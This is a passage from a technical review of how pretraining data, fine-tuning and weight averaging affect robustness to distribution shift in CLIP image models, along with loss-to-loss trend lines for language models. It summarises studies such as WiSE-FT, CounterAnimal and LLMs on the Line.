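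θ = (1 − a) · θ₀ + a · θ₁,

where θ₀ stands for the zero-shot model's weights, θ₁ for the fine-tuned model's, and a for a number between 0 and 1. They recommend a = 0.5 when nothing is known about the images the model will meet.

| CLIP model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiSE-FT, linear classifier, a = 0.5 | 83.7 | 76.3 | 89.6 | 63.0 | 70.7 | 79.7 |
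| WiSE-FT, whole network, a = 0.5 | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 |

Averaging the whole network produced a model that was more accurate than both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on all six test sets. Its average accuracy on the five shifts was 76.9%, compared with 73.4% for the zero-shot model and 68.6% for the fine-tuned model.

By Andreassen and colleagues' trend line, the averaged network recovered only 1.8 of the zero-shot model's 5.8 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2. But it is also slightly more accurate on ImageNet than the fine-tuned network, which has no effective robustness. This is evidence that the gain on ImageNetV2 is not entirely due to the choice of ID test set. Shi and colleagues likewise found that WiSE-FT models kept some effective robustness when measured against two ID test sets.

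This success is easiest to explain when only the linear classifier has changed, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' scores for each class. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot and fine-tuned models make different mistakes, and that each tends to be more confident on the kind of image it handles better. Suppose the zero-shot model scores the right class for a sketch 3 points above a wrong one, and the fine-tuned model scores that wrong class 1 point above the right one. The right class then has the higher average score. When the two models disagreed, the averaged model sided more often with the zero-shot model on most of the shifts, but with the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and ImageNetV2.

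This argument doesn't carry over to whole networks, because their outputs are not linear in their weights. Averaging two networks trained from different random starting points usually produces a useless network. Averaging presumably works here because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot model and changes its weights only a little, so accuracy stays high everywhere between the two sets of weights. It is still an open question why the average outperforms both models.

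WiSE-FT also makes the outcome depend less on training settings. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model for ten passes at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The resulting models differed by 0.3 points in ImageNet accuracy and by as much as 8 points in OOD accuracy. A developer looking only at ImageNet accuracy could not have told which learning rate to choose. With averaging, a developer can use the larger learning rate and recover the OOD accuracy afterwards, trying other values of a without further training.

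The method improved OOD accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning on six more shifts, by 3.5 points on satellite images, 6.2 on wildlife photographs and 1.7 to 23.2 on the rest. ID accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points. The method also worked on a model pretrained on JFT's labels, so it does not depend on pretraining on captions.

An averaged model takes no longer to run than a single one. The main limitation is that the original model must already be able to do the task, since otherwise there is no useful θ₀ to average with. For models without a zero-shot classifier, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) first fits a linear probe, then averages the probed model with its fine-tuned version. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) combines averaging with a different fine-tuning method and also trains a new model to imitate the averaged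 one.

### Fine-tuning with the pretraining loss

Ordinary fine-tuning changes CLIP's objective as well as its data, since the model learns to predict one of a fixed list of classes. In *Finetune like you pretrain*, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) kept the original objective. They turned each label into a phrase such as "a photo of a small [class name]" and continued contrastive training on the image-phrase pairs, updating both the image network and the text network. The fine-tuned model classifies images the same way zero-shot CLIP does.

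Over seven shifts, five of them from ImageNet, this method's average OOD accuracy was 4.2 points higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning and over 1 point higher than that of the two-step method. Its ID accuracy was also higher, by 1.8 and 1.2 points respectively. Weight averaging improved it further. On ImageNet and its shifts, the method with weight averaging beat WiSE-FT with ordinary fine-tuning by 1.6 points ID and 2 points OOD.

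It isn't clear why the method works. Goyal and colleagues tried ordinary fine-tuning with the same phrases and with both networks updated, and it did worse, so neither the phrases nor the text network's training accounts for the gain. A batch often contains several images of the same class, and the contrastive objective then pushes an image away from phrases that describe it correctly. They noticed this flaw, but correcting it made the results worse.

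Fine-tuning with the same contrastive objective used in pretraining doesn't prevent the loss of OOD accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues applied weight averaging to BASIC-L, a large model similar to CLIP that its developers had fine-tuned contrastively. Averaging raised its accuracy on the five ImageNet shifts by more than 7 points, so contrastive fine-tuning must have left considerable room for improvement. Contrastive fine-tuning also needs a text network, so it can't be used on models pretrained on images alone.

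### What survives on wildlife photographs

On iWildCam's wildlife photographs, pretrained models keep their higher trend line after fine-tuning. Ramanujan and colleagues followed their models through 12 passes of fine-tuning and found no sign of the rise and fall that Andreassen and colleagues had seen. At each stage, the models were scattered around the same line.

The number of pretraining images still mattered after fine-tuning, and the detail of their labels had some effect. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 broader ones lowered the trend line slightly, and using only 17 lowered it further. Even models pretrained with five classes were much more robust than models trained from scratch.

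The source of the images mattered only when they looked unnatural. iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, did no better than ImageNet, even though the task was to identify animals. Computer-generated fractals helped far less than photographs, even with ten times as many images. Images from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates realistic pictures from text, worked as well as photographs at 150,000 images but fell slightly behind at a million.

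Andreassen and colleagues and Ramanujan and colleagues both found that the number of images matters when they come from outside the task's own dataset, as JFT's images did when the task was CIFAR-10. The claim that size doesn't matter is therefore supported only for images from the source that defines the trend line, and the results with fractals show that the kind of outside image matters too.

It is unclear why the benefit lasts on wildlife photographs but not, for example, on satellite images. Miller and colleagues conjecture that a model can learn things from varied viewpoints that it can't learn from fixed cameras. This would explain the difference if fine-tuning preserves that knowledge because the task still needs it. Ramanujan and colleagues found that on DomainNet, whether pretrained models follow a separate trend line depends on which two styles one compares.

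### Differences inside the models

Researchers have also looked for something inside a network that appears and disappears with effective robustness. In *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues compared 39 models, including zero-shot CLIP models, their fine-tuned versions, classifiers trained only on ImageNet, and the CLIP models that Fang, Ilharco and colleagues had trained on ImageNet-Captions. In many of the robust zero-shot models, a few numbers in the image network's output were far larger than the rest. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues call these outlier features.

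Crabbé and colleagues measured this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of each number's distance from the mean, in units of the standard deviation. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and close to 1,000 if one of 1,000 numbers is far larger than all the others. It was far above 3 in many robust zero-shot models and about 3 in the models without effective robustness. It fell during fine-tuning, and when they averaged the weights of zero-shot and fine-tuned models in different proportions, kurtosis rose and fell with effective robustness.

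Outlier features can't be necessary for robustness, because the fine-tuned models lost them but kept significant effective robustness, averaged over the five ImageNet shifts. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that large and varied pretraining data produce both outlier features and robustness. If so, outlier features could help a developer recognise a robust model without a shifted test set, but adding them to a model would not make it robust.

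Fine-tuning also changed what the most influential directions in the output represented. In two of OpenAI's zero-shot models, the most influential direction responded to textures such as "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated". After fine-tuning, the corresponding directions responded best to specific scenes, such as a tennis court or a martial arts gym. The number of concepts a model represented did not reliably indicate its robustness, because some non-robust CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions represented as many concepts as robust models did.

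In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) studied how models respond to altered images. One can describe an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The phases carry most of the information about edges and shapes. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues kept an image's phases but gradually replaced its amplitudes with those of another image, so that a person could still recognise the object. They recorded how much each model's predictions fluctuated and how soon its answer changed.

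Among 33 CLIP models made by averaging zero-shot and fine-tuned weights, those that reacted less to these changes had higher OOD accuracy. The r² was often 0.9 or more on ImageNetV2 and synthetic corruptions, and ImageNet accuracy predicted OOD accuracy much less well. But the 33 models came from only three pairs of originals, so almost any property that changes smoothly between two sets of weights could give a high r². For CIFAR-10 models, the same measures often failed to predict OOD accuracy, and none predicted it across all the shifts.

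### Work from 2025

Later work has tested more fine-tuning methods. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, compared seven, including full fine-tuning, linear probes and methods that train small modules added to a frozen network. They started from a vision transformer pretrained on the 21,000-class version of ImageNet, fine-tuned it on one DomainNet style and tested it on the others. OOD accuracy closely followed ID accuracy, with no trade-off between the two. But on a dataset of 256 object classes, accuracy under adversarial attack rose to about 25% early in training and then fell to about 10%, while ordinary accuracy stayed high.

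This result is compatible with the earlier ones. The study did not measure effective robustness, which can fall even when ID and OOD accuracy both rise. Its starting model also had no zero-shot classifier for DomainNet, so it had no initial OOD accuracy for fine-tuning to reduce. CLIP starts with high accuracy on sketches and renditions, which fine-tuning can reduce.

Weight averaging is also used outside image models. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies it to models trained on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Late in this training, a model is more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, but its attempts become less varied, so it benefits less from trying many times. Averaging early and late weights preserved both first-attempt accuracy and the benefit of repeated attempts. The paper studies variety rather than distribution shift, but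 the loss is similar in that continued training improves the measured skill and erodes one the pretrained model already had.

### Which explanation the evidence favours

Andreassen and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning returns models to the trend line by making them forget their pretraining data. When they fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63% but did not improve effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1. Fine-tuning with ImageNet's class list instead of CIFAR-10's also made no difference.

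These results are evidence against forgetting as the explanation on CIFAR-10.1, but CIFAR-10.1 re-creates the ID test set, so there may have been little to forget. Midway through fine-tuning, a pretrained model classifies CIFAR-10 images largely with general features, which work about as well on CIFAR-10.1. Later it learns CIFAR-10's peculiarities, and its ID accuracy catches up. A randomly initialised model has learned only from CIFAR-10, so it never goes through the earlier stage. The same reasoning explains most of what happens on ImageNetV2. Repeating the experiment with CLIP and renditions would be a better test of forgetting.

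In Wortsman and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning lowered average accuracy on the other four ImageNet shifts. Zero-shot CLIP averaged 74.2%, the linear classifier 71.8% and the fully fine-tuned network 66.6%. About a third of the loss therefore occurs even when the features stay the same, because a classifier fitted to ImageNet uses them in a way that suits ImageNet. The rest occurs only when training changes the features, as expected under the distortion theory. This split is approximate because full fine-tuning also produces a different classifier.

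All of this is consistent with the view that training data determine robustness, as long as the fine-tuning data are counted too. Pretraining data determine which features a model starts with. Fine-tuning data then influence which of those features it relies on and, if the whole network is trained, which it keeps.

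## Which distribution shifts better pretraining data can help with

If fine-tuning data influence which features a model relies on, better pretraining data may not fix all of its failures. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) separates two reasons why a fine-tuned model fails on new images. The images may contain something absent from the fine-tuning data, such as night scenes when the model was fine-tuned only on daytime photographs. Or the fine-tuning data may have taught the model a misleading cue, such as grass as a sign of cows, in which case it may fail even on kinds of images it has seen before.

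Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a shift out-of-support if it introduces inputs that one could not reasonably draw from the training distribution, and in-support if it only changes how often familiar inputs occur. They argue that pretraining helps with out-of-support shifts but not with in-support ones.

They started by comparing 55 pretrained models, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 models trained on ImageNet from scratch. Some of the pretrained models were far above the trend line on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNetV2, none was more than 1.80 points above it, although the largest had a billion parameters and had been trained on 2 billion image-text pairs.

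### Why the starting point matters only for unfamiliar inputs

The theoretical argument uses logistic regression, which scores an input by multiplying each of its numbers by a weight and adding the results. Suppose, as in Kumar and colleagues' example, that each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and that x₂ is zero in every training example. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to the number it multiplies, so the weight on x₂ stays at its starting value. The weight on x₁ ends at the value that best fits the training data, wherever it started.

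Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove this for any number of dimensions, provided that some setting of the weights minimises the training loss. The final weights are

ŵ = w\* + (the part of the initial weights at right angles to all the training inputs),

where w\* depends only on the training data. Pretraining changes the initial weights, so it can affect only how the model treats inputs that vary in ways the training inputs did not. A misleading cue does vary in the training data, so the data fix its weight.

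The separation is less clean in a deep network. Kumar and colleagues showed with a two-layer example that fine-tuning can also spoil a good response to x₂, and a real network may not reach the same solution from every starting point. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect the pattern, but experiments are needed to test whether it holds.

### Four artificial shifts and three natural ones

Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet to create two shifts of each kind. They fine-tuned CLIP and a second pretrained model of the same design, and drew the trend line by testing one network at different stages of training from scratch.

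| Shift | Training images | Test images | Pretrained models' effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tint (in-support) | Half have a colour tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | Near zero |
| Class frequency (in-support) | Half of the classes are four times as common as the others | The frequencies are reversed | Near zero |
| New tint (out-of-support) | No tint | Random tint | Substantial |
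| Flip (out-of-support) | Upright | Upside down | Substantial |

Neither fitting a linear probe before fine-tuning nor starting from CLIP's zero-shot classifier helped with the in-support shifts. Pretraining did help with the misleading tint when 90% of the training images had their class's colour. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that randomly tinted images were then so rare that the shift was nearly out-of-support, and that the pretrained models learned more from the few they saw.

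Natural shifts mix the two kinds, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish ImageNet images from those in each shifted test set, and used it to separate the shifted images that resembled ImageNet's from those that didn't. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on the images that didn't resemble ImageNet's, even after the researchers adjusted for image difficulty. On ImageNetV2, the models had very little effective robustness on either group, perhaps because that test set is harder than ImageNet but not visually new.

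The in-support parts contained only 162 of ImageNet-Sketch's 50,889 images and 588 of ImageNet-R's 30,000. ObjectNet had fewer than 50 such images, too few to test. The artificial shifts are therefore the stronger evidence about misleading cues.

All of these models were fully fine-tuned on the biased data, whereas a zero-shot model is not trained on it at all. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore point out that averaging a zero-shot model with a fine-tuned one, as Wortsman and colleagues did, can help even when a misleading cue is the main problem. Their rule describes what pretraining can do for a model that is later fine-tuned on biased data.

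### Fine-tuning on 64 images

If pretraining helps a model handle unfamiliar inputs, the fine-tuning data may not need to be varied, only free of misleading cues. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA portraits, where 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a model can use gender as a cue for hair colour.

They took portraits of women and used an image-editing model to change only the hair, from blond to brown or black or the reverse. They put each original and its edited copy in the new training set, so only hair colour distinguished the two classes. A CLIP model fine-tuned on 64 of these images had both high accuracy and high effective robustness. The same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA had very little effective robustness. Models trained from scratch on the edited images were also robust, but much less accurate, even with many more images.

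The small training set contained no men, and the pretrained model generalized from women to men better than the models trained from scratch. This fits the rule, with pretraining helping the model handle new faces and the edited images removing the cue. But fine-tuning started from CLIP's zero-shot classifier for "blond" and "non-blond", and 64 images may have been too few to change it much. The method also required more data than those 64 images, because the researchers chose the training settings by averaging results over 32 small sets drawn from a pool of 16,000 images.

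On satellite images, pretraining raised effective robustness on the worst region. Retraining a model's last layer so that every region of the world counts equally also raised it, and combining the two raised it most. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different images, as one would expect if they address different failures. Miller and colleagues had found that ImageNet pretraining left models on the same trend line for this task, so the gain from pretraining here may depend on CLIP's broader data.

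### Misleading cues in web data

Zero-shot CLIP avoids ImageNet's misleading cues only because it learns from web data, which have misleading cues of their own. Wang and colleagues looked for these with CounterAnimal, their dataset of animals on easy and hard backgrounds. They labelled the backgrounds of iNaturalist photographs by hand, tested a CLIP ViT-B/32 model trained on 400 million LAION image-text pairs, and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. The model recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% of those in trees.

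| Model | Training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to choose the photographs) | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9 | 63.3 | 17.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B (filtered) | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |
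| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

The first row makes the problem look worse than it is, because the photographs were chosen based on that model's failures. Other CLIP models of the same design dropped by about 24 points.

Training ViT-L/14 on five times as many LAION pairs barely reduced the drop, while filtered data and larger networks reduced it a lot. Wang and colleagues conclude that better data and larger models make CLIP less dependent on misleading cues, and they report that this also holds for effective robustness, but their accuracies suggest otherwise. On the logit scale, a line fitted to five LAION-2B models (those larger than ViT-B/32 or with finer image patches) predicts the hard-group accuracy of the five comparable models trained on filtered data to within 1.5 points, with errors in both directions. OpenAI's models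 also lie on both sides of this line. Filtering seems to have reduced the drop by making CLIP better at recognising animals in general.

A line fitted to Wang and colleagues' 15 ImageNet models is only about 2.5 points higher. CLIP's disadvantage on these photographs is small compared with its lead on renditions.

Not all of the drop comes from backgrounds. For the DataComp model, *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* reports a gap of around 10 points with or without a method that masks the background.

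Wang and colleagues also argue that CLIP's training method doesn't reliably stop a model from using a misleading cue. They extended Xue and colleagues' mathematical model, in which a contrastively trained model correctly classified 69% of images like a cow on a beach when the background cue was as strong as the animal's own features. With a cue one and a half times as strong, accuracy on such images is at most 50%. They also fine-tuned CLIP on images in which each class usually had its own background colour. Contrastive training gave no real advantage over ordinary fine-tuning, even with captions that named the colour.

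### Test sets built around one group's errors

Choosing test images that one model gets wrong favours models that make different mistakes. Suppose two models each classify 80% of images correctly and their mistakes are independent. On the images that the first model gets wrong, it scores 0% and the second still scores 80%. This kind of selection makes CLIP look better on ImageNet-A and worse on CounterAnimal. The effect is weaker on CounterAnimal because Wang and colleagues picked whole backgrounds instead of single photographs.

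CLIP's results on test sets of sketches and renditions can indirectly overstate its robustness, because its training data contain such images. Wang and colleagues therefore object to treating these results as a measure of its general robustness.

CLIP is more robust to misleading cues in ImageNet. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) orders the images in each ImageNet class by how strongly they show cues such as a typical background, and computes effective robustness from accuracy at the two ends of the ranking. CLIP's effective robustness dropped significantly when a linear classifier was trained on its features using ImageNet. *From What to How* (2025) also finds CLIP more robust than linear classifiers to misleading cues around ImageNet classes, though worse with ambiguous class names and text within images. Pretraining on other data can thus protect a model from a benchmark's misleading cues,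 as long as the model isn't then trained on the benchmark.

### Falling trends inside a rising average

A trend line relates average accuracies, and an average can hide groups of images on which better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such groups in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each classified correctly. They then used an algorithm to search for the subset on which OOD accuracy fell most consistently as ID accuracy rose, and measured the final correlation on models not used in the search.

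| OOD test set | Correlation of ID and OOD accuracy, all examples | Largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) |
| Online comments about other groups of people | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) |
| Wildlife photographs from another camera | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) |
| Sketches, after training on other styles | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) |

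Average accuracy can rise as models improve even when accuracy on most examples falls. Suppose that going from a weaker model to a better one lowers accuracy from 60% to 57% on 70% of the images and raises it from 60% to 80% on the rest. Overall accuracy still rises, from 60% to 63.9%.

A search through so many images has a good chance of finding a subset with a falling trend. Random subsets kept the rising trend, and the most frequently misclassified images usually showed little trend at all, so small samples or hard images alone don't explain the result. In a task with two answers, a falling trend could also appear if models trade mistakes on one answer for mistakes on the other. That is unlikely for the X-rays, because healthy patients made up 39% of the chosen subset and 38% of the whole set. It is less clear what the chosen images have in common. One group of lung-lining conditions was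 somewhat more frequent in the X-ray subset (68% against 61%), and automatically generated descriptions of the other subsets were unreliable.

The sketches had the smallest such subset, as we would expect from Cohen-Wang and colleagues' distinction if a change of style mainly tests a model on unfamiliar inputs, but one test set of this kind is weak evidence.

Effective robustness has the same problem. If a test set consists of several groups of images, a model's effective robustness is the weighted average of its advantage in each group over reference models with the same ID accuracy. A model that is 10 points ahead on 70% of the images and 10 points behind on the others has an effective robustness of +4. In a group whose trend line slopes downward, a model that stays on the line has zero effective robustness but still gets less accurate as its ID accuracy improves.

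Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, found differences of this kind within ImageNet's validation images, using other researchers' labels for what makes each image unusual. For a given overall accuracy, zero-shot CLIP was above the other models' trend for six of ten factors, including texture, shape and colour. It was on the trend for unusual backgrounds and below it for unusual poses and partly visible objects. CLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION image-text pairs followed the same trend for each factor, so more data from the same source did not remove the weaknesses.

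Salaudeen and colleagues also tested zero-shot models trained on images and text. On the chosen subsets, these models' OOD accuracy rose with their ID accuracy, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. They caution against reading this as robustness, because the models had not trained on the ID data, or may have trained on all of it. The result does suggest that the falling trends come from cues in a particular training set. Salaudeen and colleagues did not compute effective robustness or use any ImageNet test set, so we don't know whether CLIP's gains on ObjectNet or ImageNet-R hide losses of this kind.

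### Shifts on which researchers have tested the claim

Most experiments that compared trend lines across pretraining datasets used shifts that introduce something ImageNet lacks. Nguyen and colleagues found that models pretrained on different web sources fell on separate lines under such shifts, but not on ImageNetV2. Mayilvahanan and colleagues and Kempf and colleagues studied drawings, and Ramanujan and colleagues studied new camera locations. The evidence that pretraining data determines the trend line is strongest for changes of style, with some for new viewpoints and places.

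There is much less evidence that better pretraining data helps when misleading cues change. Researchers usually compute effective robustness only where the reference models form a tight, rising line, and *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that benchmarks with such lines lack the harmful changes in misleading cues. If that is right, researchers have mostly measured effective robustness where such cues matter least. CounterAnimal is an exception, but the CLIP models tested on it differed in many ways besides their data. None of these studies changed how often animals appear against each background in CLIP's pretraining data, which would directly test whether better data can raise the line on this kind of shift.

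## Whether pretraining data also set the trend lines of language models

Researchers have also asked whether pretraining data determines the trend lines of language models, which learn by predicting text. If so, two models that predict the same training text equally well should do about equally well on new tasks, even if their designs differ.

### Question answering after fine-tuning

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, came closest to repeating the image experiments. They tested more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. Their ID test set was SQuAD, which contains questions about Wikipedia passages. Their 15 OOD test sets contained questions about news reports, product reviews, medical articles and other texts. They scored answers by F1, which measures how closely the words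 of a model's answer match those of the correct answer.

Models fine-tuned on SQuAD in the usual way fell close to a single line, whatever their architecture. Size had little relation to effective robustness among fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models, and two training methods designed to improve robustness did not help.

Fine-tuning often returns image models to the trend line, and it seems to do the same to these language models. Their shared line may therefore hide effects of their different pretraining corpora. Models that answered without any training on SQuAD, or with only a few examples in the prompt, were well above the line on average. The best fine-tuned model scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best model that relied on examples in its prompt, but the two did about equally well on the OOD sets. When Awadalla and colleagues raised the number of fine-tuning examples for GPT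 models from 16 to 1,024, effective robustness fell.

Some of this gap may come from using SQuAD as the only ID test set, as in the dispute over ImageNet. Either way, models fine-tuned on one dataset provide little evidence about the effect of their pretraining data.

### From accuracy to loss

Later studies therefore tested language models right after pretraining and measured loss instead of accuracy. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a text is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of 5%, and a loss of 2.5 to about 8%.

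For a multiple-choice question, researchers compute the loss on the correct answer given the question. This is useful because a weak model's accuracy can stay at chance level while its loss steadily falls. But accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found that a simple equation relates a model's losses on two datasets:

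L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the model's losses on the datasets on the horizontal and vertical axes. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that such models could reach on those datasets with unlimited parameters and unlimited text from the same pretraining source. K sets the scale, and the exponent κ sets the curvature. The equation is a shifted power law, and its graph is called a loss-to-loss curve. Subtracting E_x and E_y from the respective losses and taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, much as the logit scale straightens the trend for accuracies. Since lower losses are better, a model with effective robustness would be below the curve.

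For models pretrained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text, they estimated K = 0.93, κ = 1.08, E_x = 1.97 and E_y = 2.12 when the test was HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage. A model with a training loss of 3.0 should then have a HellaSwag loss of

0.93 · (3.0 − 1.97)^1.08 + 2.12 = 3.08.

Reducing the training loss to 2.5 should reduce the HellaSwag loss by almost as much, to 2.59. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the exponent was only 0.36. The same reduction in training loss should lower the ARC-Easy loss by 1.0, from 4.8 to 3.8, and a further reduction of just 0.3 should lower it by almost another 1.0.

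Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 528 models on six datasets to fit such curves. The curves also predicted the losses of models trained with 20 times as much computing power. The estimated loss floor on HellaSwag was 2.12 for FineWeb-Edu and 2.48 for StarCoder, a collection of computer code, so a model trained on unlimited code would still do worse on this test than one trained on enough FineWeb-Edu. These floors are hard to estimate, and the researchers suspect that errors in them cause many of the poor predictions. They also used only one architecture and one training recipe, so they couldn't tell whether anything besides data changes the curves.

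### Changing one factor at a time

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested whether pretraining data also set the trend lines of language models, using more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training). They trained Llama and Mamba models with about 420 million parameters. Llama is a transformer, which compares each token with earlier ones, while Mamba is a state-space model, which carries forward a running summary of the text. They trained each model on one of three datasets: FineWeb-Edu, C4 (general web text) or The Pile (a mixture of sources, used here without its copyrighted parts). They also included public models with up to 20 billion parameters, most of them trained on The Pile.

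The checkpoints from each training setup traced a curve. The researchers then changed one factor, trained new models from scratch and checked whether they fell on the original curve. They couldn't train models for every combination of data, architecture and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so they compared models that differed in only one of the three.

Changing the pretraining data moved the curve far more than changing anything else. Losses were converted to bits per byte of text so that models with different tokenizers could be compared. Over a range of 2 bits per byte, the area between the curves was 0.22 when the data changed, an average gap of 0.11 bits per byte. The area was 0.02 when the architecture, model size, context length or optimizer settings changed, and 0.01 when the tokenizer changed.

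Most models trained with the Adam optimizer failed to learn properly, so the tests of optimizer settings compare different learning rates, schedules and weight decay only for models trained with AdamW.

Two smaller differences are harder to classify. Public models trained on The Pile followed a slightly different curve from those trained on a version without duplicate documents. Removing duplicates changes how much of the training text comes from each kind of document, so this difference fits the view that the distribution matters. Llama models from FineWeb's developers were also clearly off the curves of Mayilvahanan and colleagues' own models, despite having the same training data. The developers' models use weight tying, which means they read and predict tokens with the same weights, and the other models do not. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggested this as a possible cause but didn't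 test it. The developers' models were also about four times as large. If weight tying is responsible, a fairly minor design choice can move the curve.

### How closely Llama and Mamba agree

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also compared individual models after training on about 8 billion tokens. The table shows the losses of their larger models on two general text collections and three tests. MMLU is a set of exam questions on many subjects.

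| Training data | Model | FineWeb-Edu | The Pile | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 4.02 | 3.01 | 5.27 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.89 | 3.02 | 5.73 | 2.24 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 2.75 | 3.23 | 6.07 | 4.51 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 2.75 | 3.26 | 5.96 | 4.46 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 4.13 | 2.94 | 6.34 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 4.05 | 2.95 | 6.25 | 5.33 |

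On HellaSwag, architecture makes almost no difference. The clearest evidence for the effect of data comes from comparing models trained on The Pile with models trained on C4. Their losses on FineWeb-Edu, which none of them trained on, are nearly equal, yet the C4 models do better on HellaSwag and the Pile models do better on MMLU. The smaller models in the comparison showed the same pattern. A single measure of general ability can't explain both results. These results resemble Nguyen and colleagues' finding that different sources of web images help with different distribution shifts.

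The architectures match less closely elsewhere. On ARC-Easy, the two FineWeb-Edu models differ by 0.46, more than the difference between training on The Pile and on C4. When trained on either of the other two datasets, Llama also did better than Mamba on The Pile, by 0.08 to 0.17 across two model sizes, although their losses on their own training source were almost the same. These differences could be partly noise, but their consistency suggests that architecture has a small effect on some kinds of text. Averaging over many tests, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did for their main curves, can hide such effects.

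### The choice of horizontal axis

Unlike image models, pretrained language models have no paired ID and OOD test sets. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used loss on FineWeb-Edu as the horizontal axis for all models, including those trained on other text. They call this choice arbitrary and say it doesn't affect their results, and they repeated the main comparisons with C4 loss instead.

This is right about which factors move the curve, but the choice of horizontal axis can change which pretraining dataset looks best, as Shi and colleagues found with image models. Of two Mamba models, one trained on C4 and the other on FineWeb-Edu, each looks better when the horizontal axis shows loss on the other's training dataset. The C4 model has a higher FineWeb-Edu loss than the FineWeb-Edu model but a slightly lower HellaSwag loss. If HellaSwag loss falls about one for one with loss on general text, as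 it does between the two sizes of Mamba, the C4 model's HellaSwag loss is about 0.48 lower than one would expect from the FineWeb-Edu model. With C4 loss on the horizontal axis, the C4 model is at 3.17 and the FineWeb-Edu model is at 3.66, so the FineWeb-Edu model's HellaSwag loss is about 0.42 lower than one would expect from the C4 model.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found a similar reversal in another group's results. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the ranking of models trained on C4 and models trained on the RedPajama dataset reversed when the horizontal axis switched from C4 loss to loss on computer code in 100 languages. A developer choosing a dataset therefore can't rely on a single loss-to-loss plot. One remedy is to measure loss on text from neither dataset, as in the comparison of The Pile with C4 above,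 though that text may still resemble one dataset more than the other.

### Further tests of the claim

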